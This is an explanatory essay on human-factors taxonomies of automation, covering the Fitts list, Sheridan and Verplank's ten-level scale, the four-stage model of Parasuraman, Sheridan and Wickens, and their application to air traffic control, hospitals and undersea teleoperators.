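# Stages, levels and degree of automation: the taxonomies and the dispute over them

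## Why researchers grade automation

Levels, stages and degrees of automation describe how people and machines divide a job. The terms come from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In 2000 Sheridan and the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens also classified automation by which of four kinds of mental work the machine does: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. Later researchers merged the two schemes into a single ranking, the degree of automation. They wanted a ranking because the effects of automation seem to depend on how much there is. More automation tends to help while the machine works and to hurt when it fails.

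Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens define automation as a device or system that performs, partly or fully, a function that a person did or could do. This deliberately wide definition includes machines that only help a person and machines that do work nobody ever did by hand. The 2003 design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines automation more narrowly, as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person formerly carried out. Read strictly, that wording excludes partial help and new work. Yet the same chapter of the standard includes a table of levels of automation, from high to low, so the FAA needed grades too.

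Parking shows why classifying a task as either automated or not is too coarse. Some cars beep as the bumper nears a wall, some draw their predicted path on a screen, some steer while the driver works the pedals, and some park themselves while the driver stands outside. All of these automate parking in some sense, but when a sensor fails, a driver who has only ever had the beeper will cope far more easily than one who has not steered into a space for five years.

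Hospitals have the same gradations, with more at stake. A patient recovering from surgery may receive a painkiller from an infusion pump, a motorised device that delivers a drug at a set rate. A bedside monitor can alert the nurse that the patient's breathing has slowed. A more capable system can combine this sign with falling blood oxygen and the recent doses, and diagnose too much painkiller. It might then recommend a lower dose, or reset the pump itself. A hospital can automate some of these functions without the others. For example, it can automate the diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or let the doctor's own diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of treatment.

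### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Human factors researchers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. Nearly every discussion of it starts from Fitts (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues for the board developing America's future air traffic control.

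The group judged that people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. It judged that machines were better at five: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation), and doing many things at once.

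Some entries were based on measurements. In one flight experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments; an autopilot would have responded much sooner. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build.

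Read literally, the Fitts list is a simple rule for assigning each function to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. For example, the monitor should watch the patient's oxygen all night, and the doctor should weigh up an unusual case. The rule is a good rough description of what engineers automate, since they usually give fast, routine and computational work to the machine first. But it has been disappointing as a method for designing a particular system, for several reasons.

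The 1951 list has aged. The group behind it wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but programs now routinely learn general rules from examples. An updated list would age in the same way. The comparison also has a logical difficulty, because a designer who can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's has mostly specified a machine to do it. Designers who followed this method to its conclusion would give machines every function that anyone can describe and leave people the rest. By 1962 Fitts himself regarded his attempt at a list as trivial and somewhat misleading.

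A hospital that knows machines calculate faster still does not know what the pump will cost to maintain, how long the nurses will need to learn it, or whether they will be able to set a dose by hand after two years without doing so. Fitts and his colleagues named cost, training, maintenance and the loss of unused skills as matters for the designer, but left them out of their comparison.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, make the most radical objection. Lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA) treat a machine as a substitute for a person that leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Once the ward has its alarm, for example, nurses may look in less often, learn which alarms they can ignore, and spend time silencing false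 ones. The hospital could not have allocated these activities when it drew up its list of functions, because they did not exist yet.

Practitioners were unhappy too. Beevis and Essens report in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* that a NATO study group reviewed the human engineering techniques in use in different nations between 1988 and 1991 and judged function allocation the weakest class. The group then organised a workshop, where participants concluded that designers clearly needed function allocation anyway. In 1997 the field's American society staged a debate on the motion that allocating functions between humans and machines can never have a rational basis. Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998) summarised the arguments in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*. Woods spoke against the motion, which is consistent with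 what he wrote five years later, since one can reject the list and still think that reasoned design is possible.

*Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, begins with two questions: is complete automation mandatory, for instance for safety, and is it achievable? If the answer to either is no, someone must divide the tasks between person and machine. But dividing whole tasks leaves out cases where both contribute to the same decision. Levels of automation were an attempt to describe those cases.

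The 1951 report already contained a crude four-step scale of automation, 27 years earlier than the ten-step one. Before comparing the abilities of people and machines, Fitts's group sketched four possible roles for people in future air traffic control. The system might be fully automatic, or automatic with people monitoring it. Machines might do most of the work while people performed certain critical functions, or people might stay in control with better displays and computers to help them.

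### Supervisory control

By the time Sheridan and Verplank wrote, computers had made the middle of that range much more common. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes people's new job, supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer runs the task. The name comes from an analogy with office life, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

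Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict definition of supervisory control, which requires the computer to close the control loop, and a broad one, which does not. A machine closes a loop when it senses the results of its actions and corrects the next one, as a thermostat does. In the strict sense, a doctor supervises a pump that reads the patient's breathing and adjusts the dose by itself within limits the doctor has set. The broad sense also covers a pump that turns a typed dose into motor movements without sensing the patient, and a computer that only condenses large amounts of data into one display. These cases can look alike to the doctor, who sees and acts through the computer in all of them.

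The supervisor's work follows a cycle of five steps. On the ward, the doctor plans the pain relief, instructs the pump, monitors it and makes small adjustments, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result for the next patient. Monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly. After intervening, the supervisor gives new instructions, while the lessons affect planning only after a long delay. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of a supervisor is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors from closing.

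How well this arrangement works depends partly on trust, and Sheridan and Hennessy stress that the supervisor's impression of the system's trustworthiness matters more than its real record. A nurse who distrusts a good pump will keep rechecking it and save no effort. Sheridan and Hennessy also cite evidence of the opposite error, that relative novices may hand a task to a computer even when they could readily see that they do it better and faster themselves.

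Fitts and his colleagues concluded that people are poor monitors and grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do. They added that a controller cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. They proposed having machines monitor people instead. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected readers to dispute this and pointed out that experiments could settle the matter.

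### What the experiments measure

The experiments that followed have mostly compared people working with different amounts of automation, and they report four kinds of outcome.

*Routine performance* is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works properly. Depending on the task, researchers may record how quickly people identify a fault, how often they reach the right decision, or how far a process strays from its target. On the ward, they might record the time from the first slow breath to a corrected dose. Because the score is joint, a good machine can raise it even if the person contributes less than before.

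*Return-to-manual performance* is how well a person does the task after the automation has broken down. Typically, the automation works reliably for a while and then stops, and researchers apply the same measures to the person working alone. Automation that stops poses a different problem from automation that presents a wrong answer as certain. A nurse whose screen goes blank at least knows that there is a diagnosis to make, while a nurse who is shown the wrong diagnosis must first notice the mistake.

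*Workload* is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate their effort, or by testing how well they do a second task with their spare attention. Workload often falls as the machine does more, but setting up and watching the machine also takes effort. The FAA standard advises designers to avoid both extremely high and extremely low workload, and notes that poor automation can add work when people are busiest and remove it when they already have too little to do.

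*Situation awareness* is knowing what is going on in the system, what it means and what will happen next. For example, the nurse might know that the patient's breathing has slowed, that the painkiller is the likely cause, and that oxygen will keep falling unless someone cuts the dose. Some researchers measure situation awareness by asking people about the state of the system. Others infer a loss of it from mistakes, such as missing a problem that the automation failed to flag or following its bad advice. Mistakes are weaker evidence, because a nurse can understand the situation and still act too late.

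More automation can improve routine work without necessarily making people respond worse when it fails. Wickens points to findings of this kind in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, a joint history of the field by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013). He calls the model that links all four effects elegant but perhaps too simple. In that model, more automation improves routine performance and lightens workload, but people lose track of the situation and do badly when they have to take over. Wickens suggests that clear displays and good training may make the difference. If so, designers can work on displays and training as well as the amount of automation.

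### Three positions

Researchers disagree about the grades themselves. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the single ordering as useful, including for design, if researchers simplify it in some places and elaborate it in others. Others would keep the taxonomies but refine them more heavily. They have to deal with the possibility that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do, a problem that the engineer David Kaber raised and that Jamieson and Skraaning accept in their reply to him. Dekker and Woods would replace "who does what" with the question of how people and machines can get along together. These camps disagree about whether the levels really form an order, what experimenters change when they raise the degree of automation, whether anyone can assign a level to a working system, and what a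 level implies for authority and responsibility. It is also an open question whether any of this applies to AI assistants whose tasks nobody fixed in advance.

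## The ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank

The ten-level scale comes from a three-page table in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a 188-page report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm with its own sensors and motors, which a person controls from somewhere safer. The report reviews what engineers and psychologists knew about controlling such machines from a distance, including undersea vehicles and their tasks, control hardware, programming languages for mechanical arms, and theories of how operators perform.

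The US Navy had a practical interest in Sheridan's research on supervisory control. The Office of Naval Research was sponsoring it, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was developing a mechanical arm for a free-swimming submersible. Divers were reaching their depth limits and risking their lives to go deeper, while a crewed submersible needed an expensive pressure hull. A teleoperator avoided both problems, but its operator had to see through a camera in murky water and work with an arm much clumsier than a hand.

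Fixed automation, which repeats the same motions every time, could not do many undersea jobs because they are different each time. Engineers also could not build a robot that would handle such jobs alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore proposed adding modest computer help and leaving the planning and the higher decisions to the operator. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) explain in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the levels were a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine.

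In a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, Sheridan and Verplank predicted that computers might replace some human functions but would place greater demands on others, increasing the need for good interaction between people and computers. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan said in 2018 that he never intended the scale's levels as "a prescription for designing automation".

### Sharing and trading control

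Sheridan's group also distinguished between sharing and trading control. An operator and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when one hands a task over to the other completely. A computer that shares control can relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend what the operator can do. A computer that has taken over control can serve as a backup in case the operator fails, or replace the operator altogether.

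Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives examples from cars. Power steering extends the driver's strength, while a lane-keeping system relieves the driver by adding some torque to the steering wheel. His third kind of sharing is partitioning, in which each party does a separate part of one function, as when the driver steers and the computer controls the speed. People can also extend machines. In some aircraft, a pilot who finds the autopilot's manoeuvre inadequate can add force to the controls without switching the autopilot off.

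Airline pilots trade control with the automation several times in a flight. They usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during take-off, may hand over vertical navigation during the climb, and often hand over both while cruising. They may take one back for the descent. Unlike sharing control, which can continue without a handover, trading it requires someone to decide when control should pass and to whom.

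SUPERMAN, an experimental system at MIT and the subject of a thesis by T. L. Brooks, is an example of trading in practice. The operator could move a remote arm by moving a replica of it, and could feel through the replica any force the arm met. The operator could also store a series of commands. To remove a nut from a bolt, for example, they guided the arm to the nut, recorded its position, and added commands to grip, make a half turn and pull gently outwards. If the arm met more than a set force as it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer let go, went back and turned it again. Otherwise, the nut was off. A second program put the nut in a box, and the operator could run both programs by pressing one button.

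Pressing that button traded control to the computer. The operator could take it back at any moment by pulling on the replica or pressing stop. But by then the replica and the remote arm might be in different positions, so even the task with a nut and a bolt required a special takeover state to deal with the mismatch.

Sheridan's group admitted that no quantitative theory corresponded to this scheme of human and computer roles. They valued it because it helped them think through which forms of computer help to build into an experiment. The ten levels need the same caution because their numbers have no unit. Nobody can say that level 6 is twice as much automation as level 3, and researchers dispute whether the levels are in a true order.

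### One decision at ten levels

Suppose an operator on a ship has to send a submersible to a leaking valve on the seabed and must choose its route. The levels below follow the short version of the scale, which Inagaki takes from a 1992 book by Sheridan.

1. The computer gives no help. The operator studies the chart, works out the possible routes and picks one.
2. The computer displays all the possible routes, and the operator chooses among them.
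3. The computer narrows them down to three, and the operator chooses one of those.
4. The computer suggests a single route, along the pipeline. The operator can follow the suggestion or ignore it, and still has to send the vehicle on its way.
5. The computer suggests the pipeline route and sends the vehicle along it if the operator approves.
6. The computer announces that the vehicle will leave by the pipeline route in two minutes. It leaves unless the operator objects.
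7. The computer sends the vehicle without waiting, and always tells the operator afterwards.
8. The computer sends the vehicle, and tells the operator only if asked.
9. The computer sends the vehicle, and decides for itself whether to tell the operator.
10. The computer chooses the route and sends the vehicle without regard to the operator, who has no part in the decision.

Levels 1 to 4 describe how much of the choosing the computer does before the operator decides. Levels 5 to 10 describe what the computer may do with its choice and what the operator learns about it. The same route-finding program could therefore run at every level from 4 to 10. The scale does not measure how well the computer chooses, so the program could be excellent or terrible at all of them.

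At level 5, a vehicle at sea waits for the operator's approval before it moves, whereas at level 6 it moves unless the operator objects. An operator who leaves the desk for ten minutes will therefore come back to a stationary vehicle at level 5 and a moving one at level 6. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the vehicle sets off in the same way, and only the report that follows differs. That difference affects whether the operator can notice a bad route in time to call the vehicle back.

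The steps are not evenly spaced, and the scale has at least one gap. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), adds a level 6.5, which he and his colleagues identified in 1998. At this level the computer tells people what it is about to do and then does it, without letting them veto it. The submersible might announce that it is turning to avoid a collision as it begins to turn. The operator cannot prevent the turn but knows why the picture on the screen has started moving.

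### The original table and the short list

The 1978 table described each level and had one column for what the human does and another for what the computer does, with arrows showing which function leads to which. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe how Sheridan and Verplank built the levels by assigning a few functions to either the human or the computer: getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Johnson and colleagues also list requesting the options, which only the human does. A footnote to the table allowed for other variations.

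Most people cite the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in 2000, which gives each level one line, although Sheridan had already published nearly the same list in 1992. A reader can take in the list quickly, and a designer can use it to compare two proposals in a meeting. But shortening the original table removed detail and changed some of the levels.

At level 1 of the short list, for example, the computer gives no assistance and the human does everything, possibly without any machine. At the original level 1, a machine seems to have carried out the human's decisions. According to the paraphrase in Designing Buildings, an online encyclopaedia of construction, the operator does the task and then turns it over to the computer to implement. In PetroWiki, a similar work for petroleum engineers, the machine also performs the operation. This makes sense for a teleoperator, since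 nobody on the ship can move the submersible by hand.

PetroWiki also separates levels 2 and 3 differently from the short list, which separates them by whether the human sees all the options or only a few. In PetroWiki's version, the computer suggests options at level 2 when the human asks for them, and at level 3 without being asked. An operator who has to ask for routes already knows there is a decision to make, while one who receives them unprompted may first learn of the decision from the computer.

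Level 6 shows most clearly what the short form loses. In the original description, the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Johnson and colleagues reproduce the diagram for this level but add the functions for telling the human what happened, which belong to level 8, so that a single diagram contains all the basic elements. Without that addition, the sequence for the submersible begins when the operator requests possible routes and the computer gets them. The operator asks the computer to select one, and it does. The operator can then approve the route, and the computer starts the vehicle.

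In the short form, the operator appears in level 6 only at the end, when the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto" before it acts. The list does not show whether the operator asked for a route, so level 6 covers both a computer answering a request and one that decided by itself that the vehicle should move. The operator's job differs between the two, because someone who has just asked for a route is waiting for the answer, whereas someone busy with another vehicle may not see the announcement.

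The change from "plenty of time" to "a restricted time" matters for design. If the operator needs five minutes to check the route against a chart of wrecks, a two-minute countdown meets the short description but not the original one. To follow the original wording, a designer would have to find out how long the check takes, while the short list requires only a countdown.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the full diagram has no function for stopping the action, although the description depends on one. They also object that it shows the work as a sequence, when an operator ready to stop the computer must watch it while it acts. This limitation applies to shared control in general, because the ten levels suit decisions that people and computers make by taking turns. When a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the steering wheel, neither one selects an action and passes it to the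 other for approval.

The short list also omits the table's title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Choosing a route is one such step, and the mission to the leaking valve has many others, such as deciding how deep to travel, where to grip the valve, how hard to turn it and when to give up. The computer might choose the route at level 7 while the operator decides where to grip at level 2. Even level 10 would mean only that the computer has complete control of one of these decisions.

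Johnson and colleagues, who would rather have designers start from how people and machines depend on each other, complain that researchers have stretched the levels to cover all the activity of complex systems. They suggest that this may explain why Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. Their complaint is mainly about how people have used the scale, and researchers can answer much of it by stating which decision a level refers to.

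### Decisions more than information

Even for a single step, the scale leaves out much of what a computer can do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens noted in 2000 that it refers mainly to selecting decisions and actions, which they regarded as the output side of a system. Inagaki likewise describes the levels as concerned with how far a machine can support or take over choosing and carrying out an action. The levels barely mention perceiving and understanding the situation, which come earlier.

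Two submersibles can therefore be at the same level and give their operators very different work. One might scan the seabed with sonar, mark the obstacles and predict the current before suggesting a route. The other might suggest a route from obstacles that the operator has spotted through a camera and typed in. Both are at level 4 because each computer suggests one route and leaves the decision to the operator, even though the first gathers most of the information itself and the second relies on the operator for almost all of it.

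The wording can be adapted to some of this earlier work. Inagaki places a computer that offers several possible diagnoses of a fault at level 2 or 3, and one that offers only the most likely diagnosis at level 4. This works because a diagnosis, like a route, is a choice among alternatives. Sonar that only gathers echoes gives the operator no alternatives to approve or veto, so most of the ten descriptions have no clear meaning for it.

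## Four stages, each with its own level

The four-stage model grew out of the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study the FAA requested. Airlines wanted the air traffic control system to handle more flights. Automation was one way to do this, but it might also leave controllers so uninvolved that they could no longer take over when the equipment failed. Wickens chaired the study's panel, and Parasuraman and Sheridan were members.

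In its first report, the panel used the ten-level scale for automation in general. In its second, it kept that scale for selecting decisions and actions, and added two more scales. One measures how much the computer does to gather and prepare information. The other covers carrying out an action and has only two values, manual and automatic. The panel reasoned that people and machines both have sensors, such as eyes and radars, and effectors, such as hands and industrial robots. Sensors and effectors interact constantly, but the panel found it convenient to consider their automation separately.

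To grade the automation of information, the panel listed six things a computer might do with raw data. It can filter the data, send each item only to the people who need it, and transform it, for example by calculating how long two aircraft have before they meet from their positions, headings and speeds. It can also attach a confidence estimate to a reading, compare sensors to catch a faulty one, and answer users' requests for information. A system that does all six has a high level of information automation, one that does some has an intermediate level, and one that does none has a low level.

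By this count, two systems that each perform three different functions are equal, even if controllers find one far more useful. The National Research Council panel described its levels as qualitative and relative, and wrote that it did not intend the scales as "dimensional, ordinal representations". Readers can easily miss this caution because the panel's table of the ten levels runs from "low" to "high".

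Two years later, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split this scheme's information automation into acquisition and analysis, and replaced its choice between manual and automatic action with a range of levels. The resulting four types of automation, which later researchers usually call stages, correspond to a simple account of what a person does between noticing something and responding to it.

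### From sensing to acting

Suppose an airliner is climbing towards its cruising altitude and will pass through the altitude of another aircraft nearby. The controller has to see both aircraft, realise that they will come too close, decide what to do, and tell one of the pilots. A computer can help with any of these four tasks.

*Information acquisition* corresponds to human sensing and attention: pointing the eyes, registering what is there, and picking out what needs a closer look. At a low level, automation may only move the sensors. A civil radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern, while a military radar may lock on to a target it has detected. At a moderate level, the computer organises the incoming information, for example by listing aircraft in order of priority or highlighting the labels of the two that need attention. At a higher level, it filters the information and shows the controller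 only selected items.

The difference between highlighting and filtering matters most when the computer is wrong. If it highlights the wrong pair of aircraft, a controller who looks around may still find the right pair on the screen, which is impossible if the computer has filtered that pair out. Highlighting has risks too, because people tend to search less carefully outside the area a computer has pointed to. But it preserves the raw data, so Parasuraman and colleagues prefer it to filtering when the automation is not highly reliable.

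*Information analysis* corresponds to working memory and inference. The controller holds several facts in mind, combines them and draws a conclusion before making a decision. In the paper, prediction is a low level of analysis automation, as when a cockpit display extends the track of a nearby aircraft to show where it is heading. Integration, which combines several variables into one value, is a higher level. Another example in the paper is a display for airports with converging runways, which saves the controller from mentally projecting one aircraft's approach path onto another's.

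It is not obvious that integration should always rank above prediction. To predict when two aircraft will meet, a computer has to integrate their positions, headings and speeds. A crude average of two readings is also integration, but it seems less advanced than a good forecast of an aircraft's path through changing winds.

*Decision and action selection* corresponds to choosing among alternatives, and the paper keeps the ten-level scale for it. The computer recommends actions at the lower levels and executes them at the higher ones. A computer that suggests turning the climbing aircraft left is at level 4, since the controller can ignore the suggestion. If a future system took control of an aircraft because neither the pilots nor the controller had acted in time, it would be at level 6 or higher. The paper draws the same contrast between existing and proposed systems that keep aircraft from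 flying into the ground.

Analysis and decision can look similar because both end with the computer presenting a conclusion, but a decision also depends on how bad the various outcomes would be. Analysis might predict that two aircraft will pass within a mile of each other. Deciding that one of them should turn left also requires comparing the options. A turn uses fuel and time, stopping the climb keeps the aircraft at a less efficient altitude, and doing nothing risks a collision. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that any system that selects decisions must make assumptions about how bad such outcomes are, whether or not its designers state those assumptions.

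*Action implementation* corresponds to carrying out the response, and automating it typically replaces a person's hand or voice. The paper's simplest example is a photocopier that can leave the sorting to the user, sort the pages itself, or also collate and staple them. Its example from air traffic control is the handoff, in which one controller passes responsibility for an aircraft to the controller of the next sector, or block of airspace. The controller makes the whole decision to hand over the aircraft, but the action is highly automated because a single key press completes the transfer.

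Parasuraman and colleagues say this four-stage account of the mind is almost certainly a "gross simplification". Real stages depend on each other and overlap in time, and people move in cycles from perception to action and back. For example, a controller considering a left turn for an aircraft will look at what is to its left, so a half-made decision leads to more information acquisition.

The machine's stages overlap as well. A computer must predict the paths of two aircraft before it can highlight them as a pair that may collide. In the paper's scheme, the highlighting is acquisition automation but the prediction is analysis, so a designer could reasonably put the same feature in either stage.

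The four stages are meant to be useful in practice, not to settle how the mind works. A designer can therefore accept them without believing that the brain has four compartments. Slides published by NASA reduce the four stages to two for simplicity: assessing the situation ("what's going on") and deciding and acting ("what do we do?"). This keeps the boundary between information and decisions, which is clearer than the one between acquisition and analysis. But it would group the controller's one-key handoff with a computer that chooses where to send the aircraft.

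### Automation profiles

A system can have a different level of automation at each stage, so its automation profile consists of four levels. Of the paper's two imaginary examples, System A has moderate to high automation of acquisition and low automation of analysis, decisions and actions, while System B has high automation of all four.

In an air traffic control room, system A might detect every aircraft, label it and put the most urgent ones at the top of a list. The controller would still have to spot conflicts, resolve them and speak to the pilots. System B would do all of this, and the controller would mostly watch. Describing system A as "fairly low automation" overall might suggest a system that helps a little with everything. With such a system, the controller would do quite different work and lose practice in different skills.

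The same level number can mean different things at different stages. Parasuraman and colleagues say that the ten decision levels can apply to the other three stages with some modification, but that the number of levels will differ. They do not give full lists for those stages. In *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, Save (2014) describes how he and his colleagues developed such lists for SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. After studying 26 automated functions, they settled on five levels of support for acquisition, five for analysis, six for decisions and eight for actions, plus an unautomated level 0 for each stage. Level 5 is therefore full automation for acquisition, but only "low-level automation" for carrying out a sequence of actions.

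One of their examples shows why a profile is useful. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets dangerously close. The pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot, if already on, flies it. Some people concluded that the pilot was "no longer in the loop".

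Save disagrees. In both versions the system selects the manoeuvre, so decision automation stays at level 4 of the SESAR scale. Action automation rises from level 2 to level 6, two levels short of the top, because the autopilot now moves the controls instead of the pilots. The pilots must monitor the manoeuvre, can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, and have to talk to the controller and take over again once the danger has passed. The profile does not show whether pilots monitor as well as they fly.

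Save also uses the stages to qualify the common view that cockpits are more automated than control rooms. In his small sample, most automation for controllers gathered or analysed information, while most automation for pilots carried out actions. Moving an aircraft's controls looks more like "real" automation than merging signals from several radars. But controllers mainly monitor, plan and communicate, so their work involves less physical action to automate.

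Not every combination of levels is possible. The ten-level scale includes execution from level 5 upwards, so the National Research Council panel applied its choice between manual and automatic action only to the lower decision levels. At level 4, a controller can speak the recommended instruction to the pilot or press a key to send it. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the controller, which leaves the controller nothing to do by hand. The 2000 paper has four separate scales but keeps the old wording for decisions, so the decision and action scales still overlap. Designers can avoid this problem by using the decision scale only to record who chooses and the action scale to record who executes.

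### Choosing a stage and a level

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to use the model to decide what to automate and how far. They set out a four-step procedure that designers repeat until they have a satisfactory design.

1. Choose which stage or stages to automate.
2. Choose a level of automation for each one.
3. Examine what this would do to human performance, and change the level if necessary. These are the primary criteria.
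4. Check the result against the reliability of the automation and the costs of wrong decisions and actions. These are the main secondary criteria. Others include manufacturing and operating costs, ease of integration with other systems, and legal liability.

Suppose a team designing a computer aid for resolving conflicts between aircraft begins with decision automation. In simulations, controllers do better with a single suggestion than with no help, but they lose track of the traffic when the computer acts without giving them time to veto. The primary criteria then leave levels 4 to 6. The team next finds that the computer's predictions are poor for climbing aircraft, where a mistake could cause a collision, so it settles on level 4. It then has to return to the first step, because controllers may not be able to judge the suggestions without a better display of the predicted paths. That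 would mean more analysis automation, which needs its own evaluation.

The paper discusses four primary criteria in detail. One is *mental workload*, which automation can reduce, as when a label showing an aircraft's altitude saves the controller from asking the pilot. Another is *situation awareness*, which can suffer because people notice changes less when someone or something else makes them. The third, *complacency*, is the failure to check automation that is usually right, and it is worst when people have several other tasks. The fourth is *skill degradation*, which follows when people stop practising what the machine does for them.

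Complacency can occur at the information stages too, when a cue directs attention away from the real problem. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the harm was greater with decision automation, but they had only one direct comparison, an experiment by Crocoll and Coury.

Reduced awareness and lost skill combine when the automation fails. In the account of the National Research Council panel, controllers who know less about the situation and are out of practice will take longer to respond. Safety then depends on the margin between two times:

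safety margin = time available − time needed to recover

Automation can reduce this margin by letting the airspace hold more aircraft, which leaves less time before two of them come too close, and it may also make the controller slower to step in. If a controller has 60 seconds and needs 40, the margin is 20 seconds. If the time available falls to 50 seconds and the time needed rises to 55, the controller is five seconds too late. The panel also warned against relying on the median response time, since half of all responses are slower than that. It admitted that nobody knew how large the loss of skill would be in air traffic control, and it recommended designing systems so that recovery does not depend on skills that are likely to fade.

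Reliability is harder to establish than it looks from calculated failure rates. Engineers often estimate it with a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works back to the events that could cause it. In the panel's example, the radar function fails if the antenna, the computers, the displays or the controller's attention fails. If each of these had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the whole function would fail about four times in a thousand. Backups greatly reduce the chance of failure. The computers fail only if the primary and the backup both fail, which would happen once in a million if each had the same independent odds.

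This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that the analyst has thought of all of them. The National Research Council panel doubted that any analyst would have foreseen the digger that cut the power supply to New York's approach control centre. Such an event can disable a computer and its backup together. A reliability of 0.997 is also an estimate of an average, and the uncertainty around it can be large. Parasuraman and colleagues repeat this warning and add that automation can fail even when nothing is broken, because the situation does not fit its designers' assumptions.

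For the cost of errors, the paper uses a standard definition of risk:

risk = probability of an error × cost of that error

Low-risk decisions are good candidates for high automation, because it hardly matters if the person has lost track of what is happening, and making people approve every trivial decision would keep them from more important work. High automation can also make sense for a dangerous decision when a person has no time to make it. For example, a nuclear reactor that develops certain serious faults shuts itself down, because its operators could not reliably respond in time.

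Save offers some evidence that designers do need to repeat these steps for each setting. Some tools for detecting conflicts between aircraft check only when the controller asks, while others raise an alert automatically. Validation reports favoured the automatic alerts in simple airspace. But where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the computer predicted their paths less accurately and the automatic tools produced too many nuisance alerts, so the on-request tools were the better compromise.

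He reports a similar result for two versions of a tool that helps controllers space out arriving aircraft. One gave a rough amount of time for an aircraft to gain or lose, such as six minutes or more. The other gave an exact speed and the moment to begin the descent. In principle, the exact version produced a more orderly stream of arrivals. But the local terrain and airspace often made its instructions impractical, and a controller who could not follow them precisely had to ignore the tool altogether. Controllers preferred the vaguer advice because they could delay an aircraft in whatever way suited the situation. The value of a level can therefore depend on local conditions that no general scale includes, although the controllers' preference does not prove that traffic flowed better.

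Parasuraman and colleagues give no weights for trading benefits against harms, which is a large gap in the procedure because automation often helps on one criterion and hurts on another. Suppose an aid reduces controllers' workload by a fifth but makes them ten seconds slower to recover from a failure. Two design teams could agree on both figures and still choose different levels, because one cares more about workload at busy times and the other about rare emergencies. In their abstract, Parasuraman and colleagues describe the model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate. This seems too strong, although measurements can rule out bad designs. Elsewhere they say more modestly that designers should not treat the model as a formula that dictates a particular stage or level.

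### How far to automate air traffic control

The paper's main worked example is the future of air traffic control, and its advice closely follows the 1998 study. It proposes an upper bound for each kind of automation.

Computers may gather, combine and display information at a high level of automation, provided that they do so reliably. They may also decide and act by themselves when there is little uncertainty or risk. Otherwise, they should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. A handoff to another controller is low-risk because everyone can predict the result. An instruction to a pilot is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

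How far action should be automated depends on the decision behind it. The National Research Council panel recommended that when the computer has narrowed the options to a few, and especially when it suggests only one, the person should carry out the action by hand or voice, even though letting the computer do it would save time and avoid typing errors. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise advise keeping some human action when a risky decision is highly automated.

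The reason is that acting gives the person a last chance to review the decision. If the computer recommends that an aircraft descend to 31,000 feet, a controller who has to tell the pilot must at least attend to the aircraft's name and the altitude, and may then remember another aircraft at 31,000 feet. A controller who only has to press "accept" can do so without reading the message, particularly after the computer has been right several hundred times.

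This argument is plausible, but its strength depends on the action. People can read an instruction aloud without thinking about it, and typing a long route takes attention away from the traffic. The panel applied the same principle to electronic messages from controllers to aircraft. It said that messages affecting control of the aircraft should load into the flight computer only if the pilot actively chooses to load them. A single key press would meet this requirement, even though it encourages much less review than entering the route by hand.

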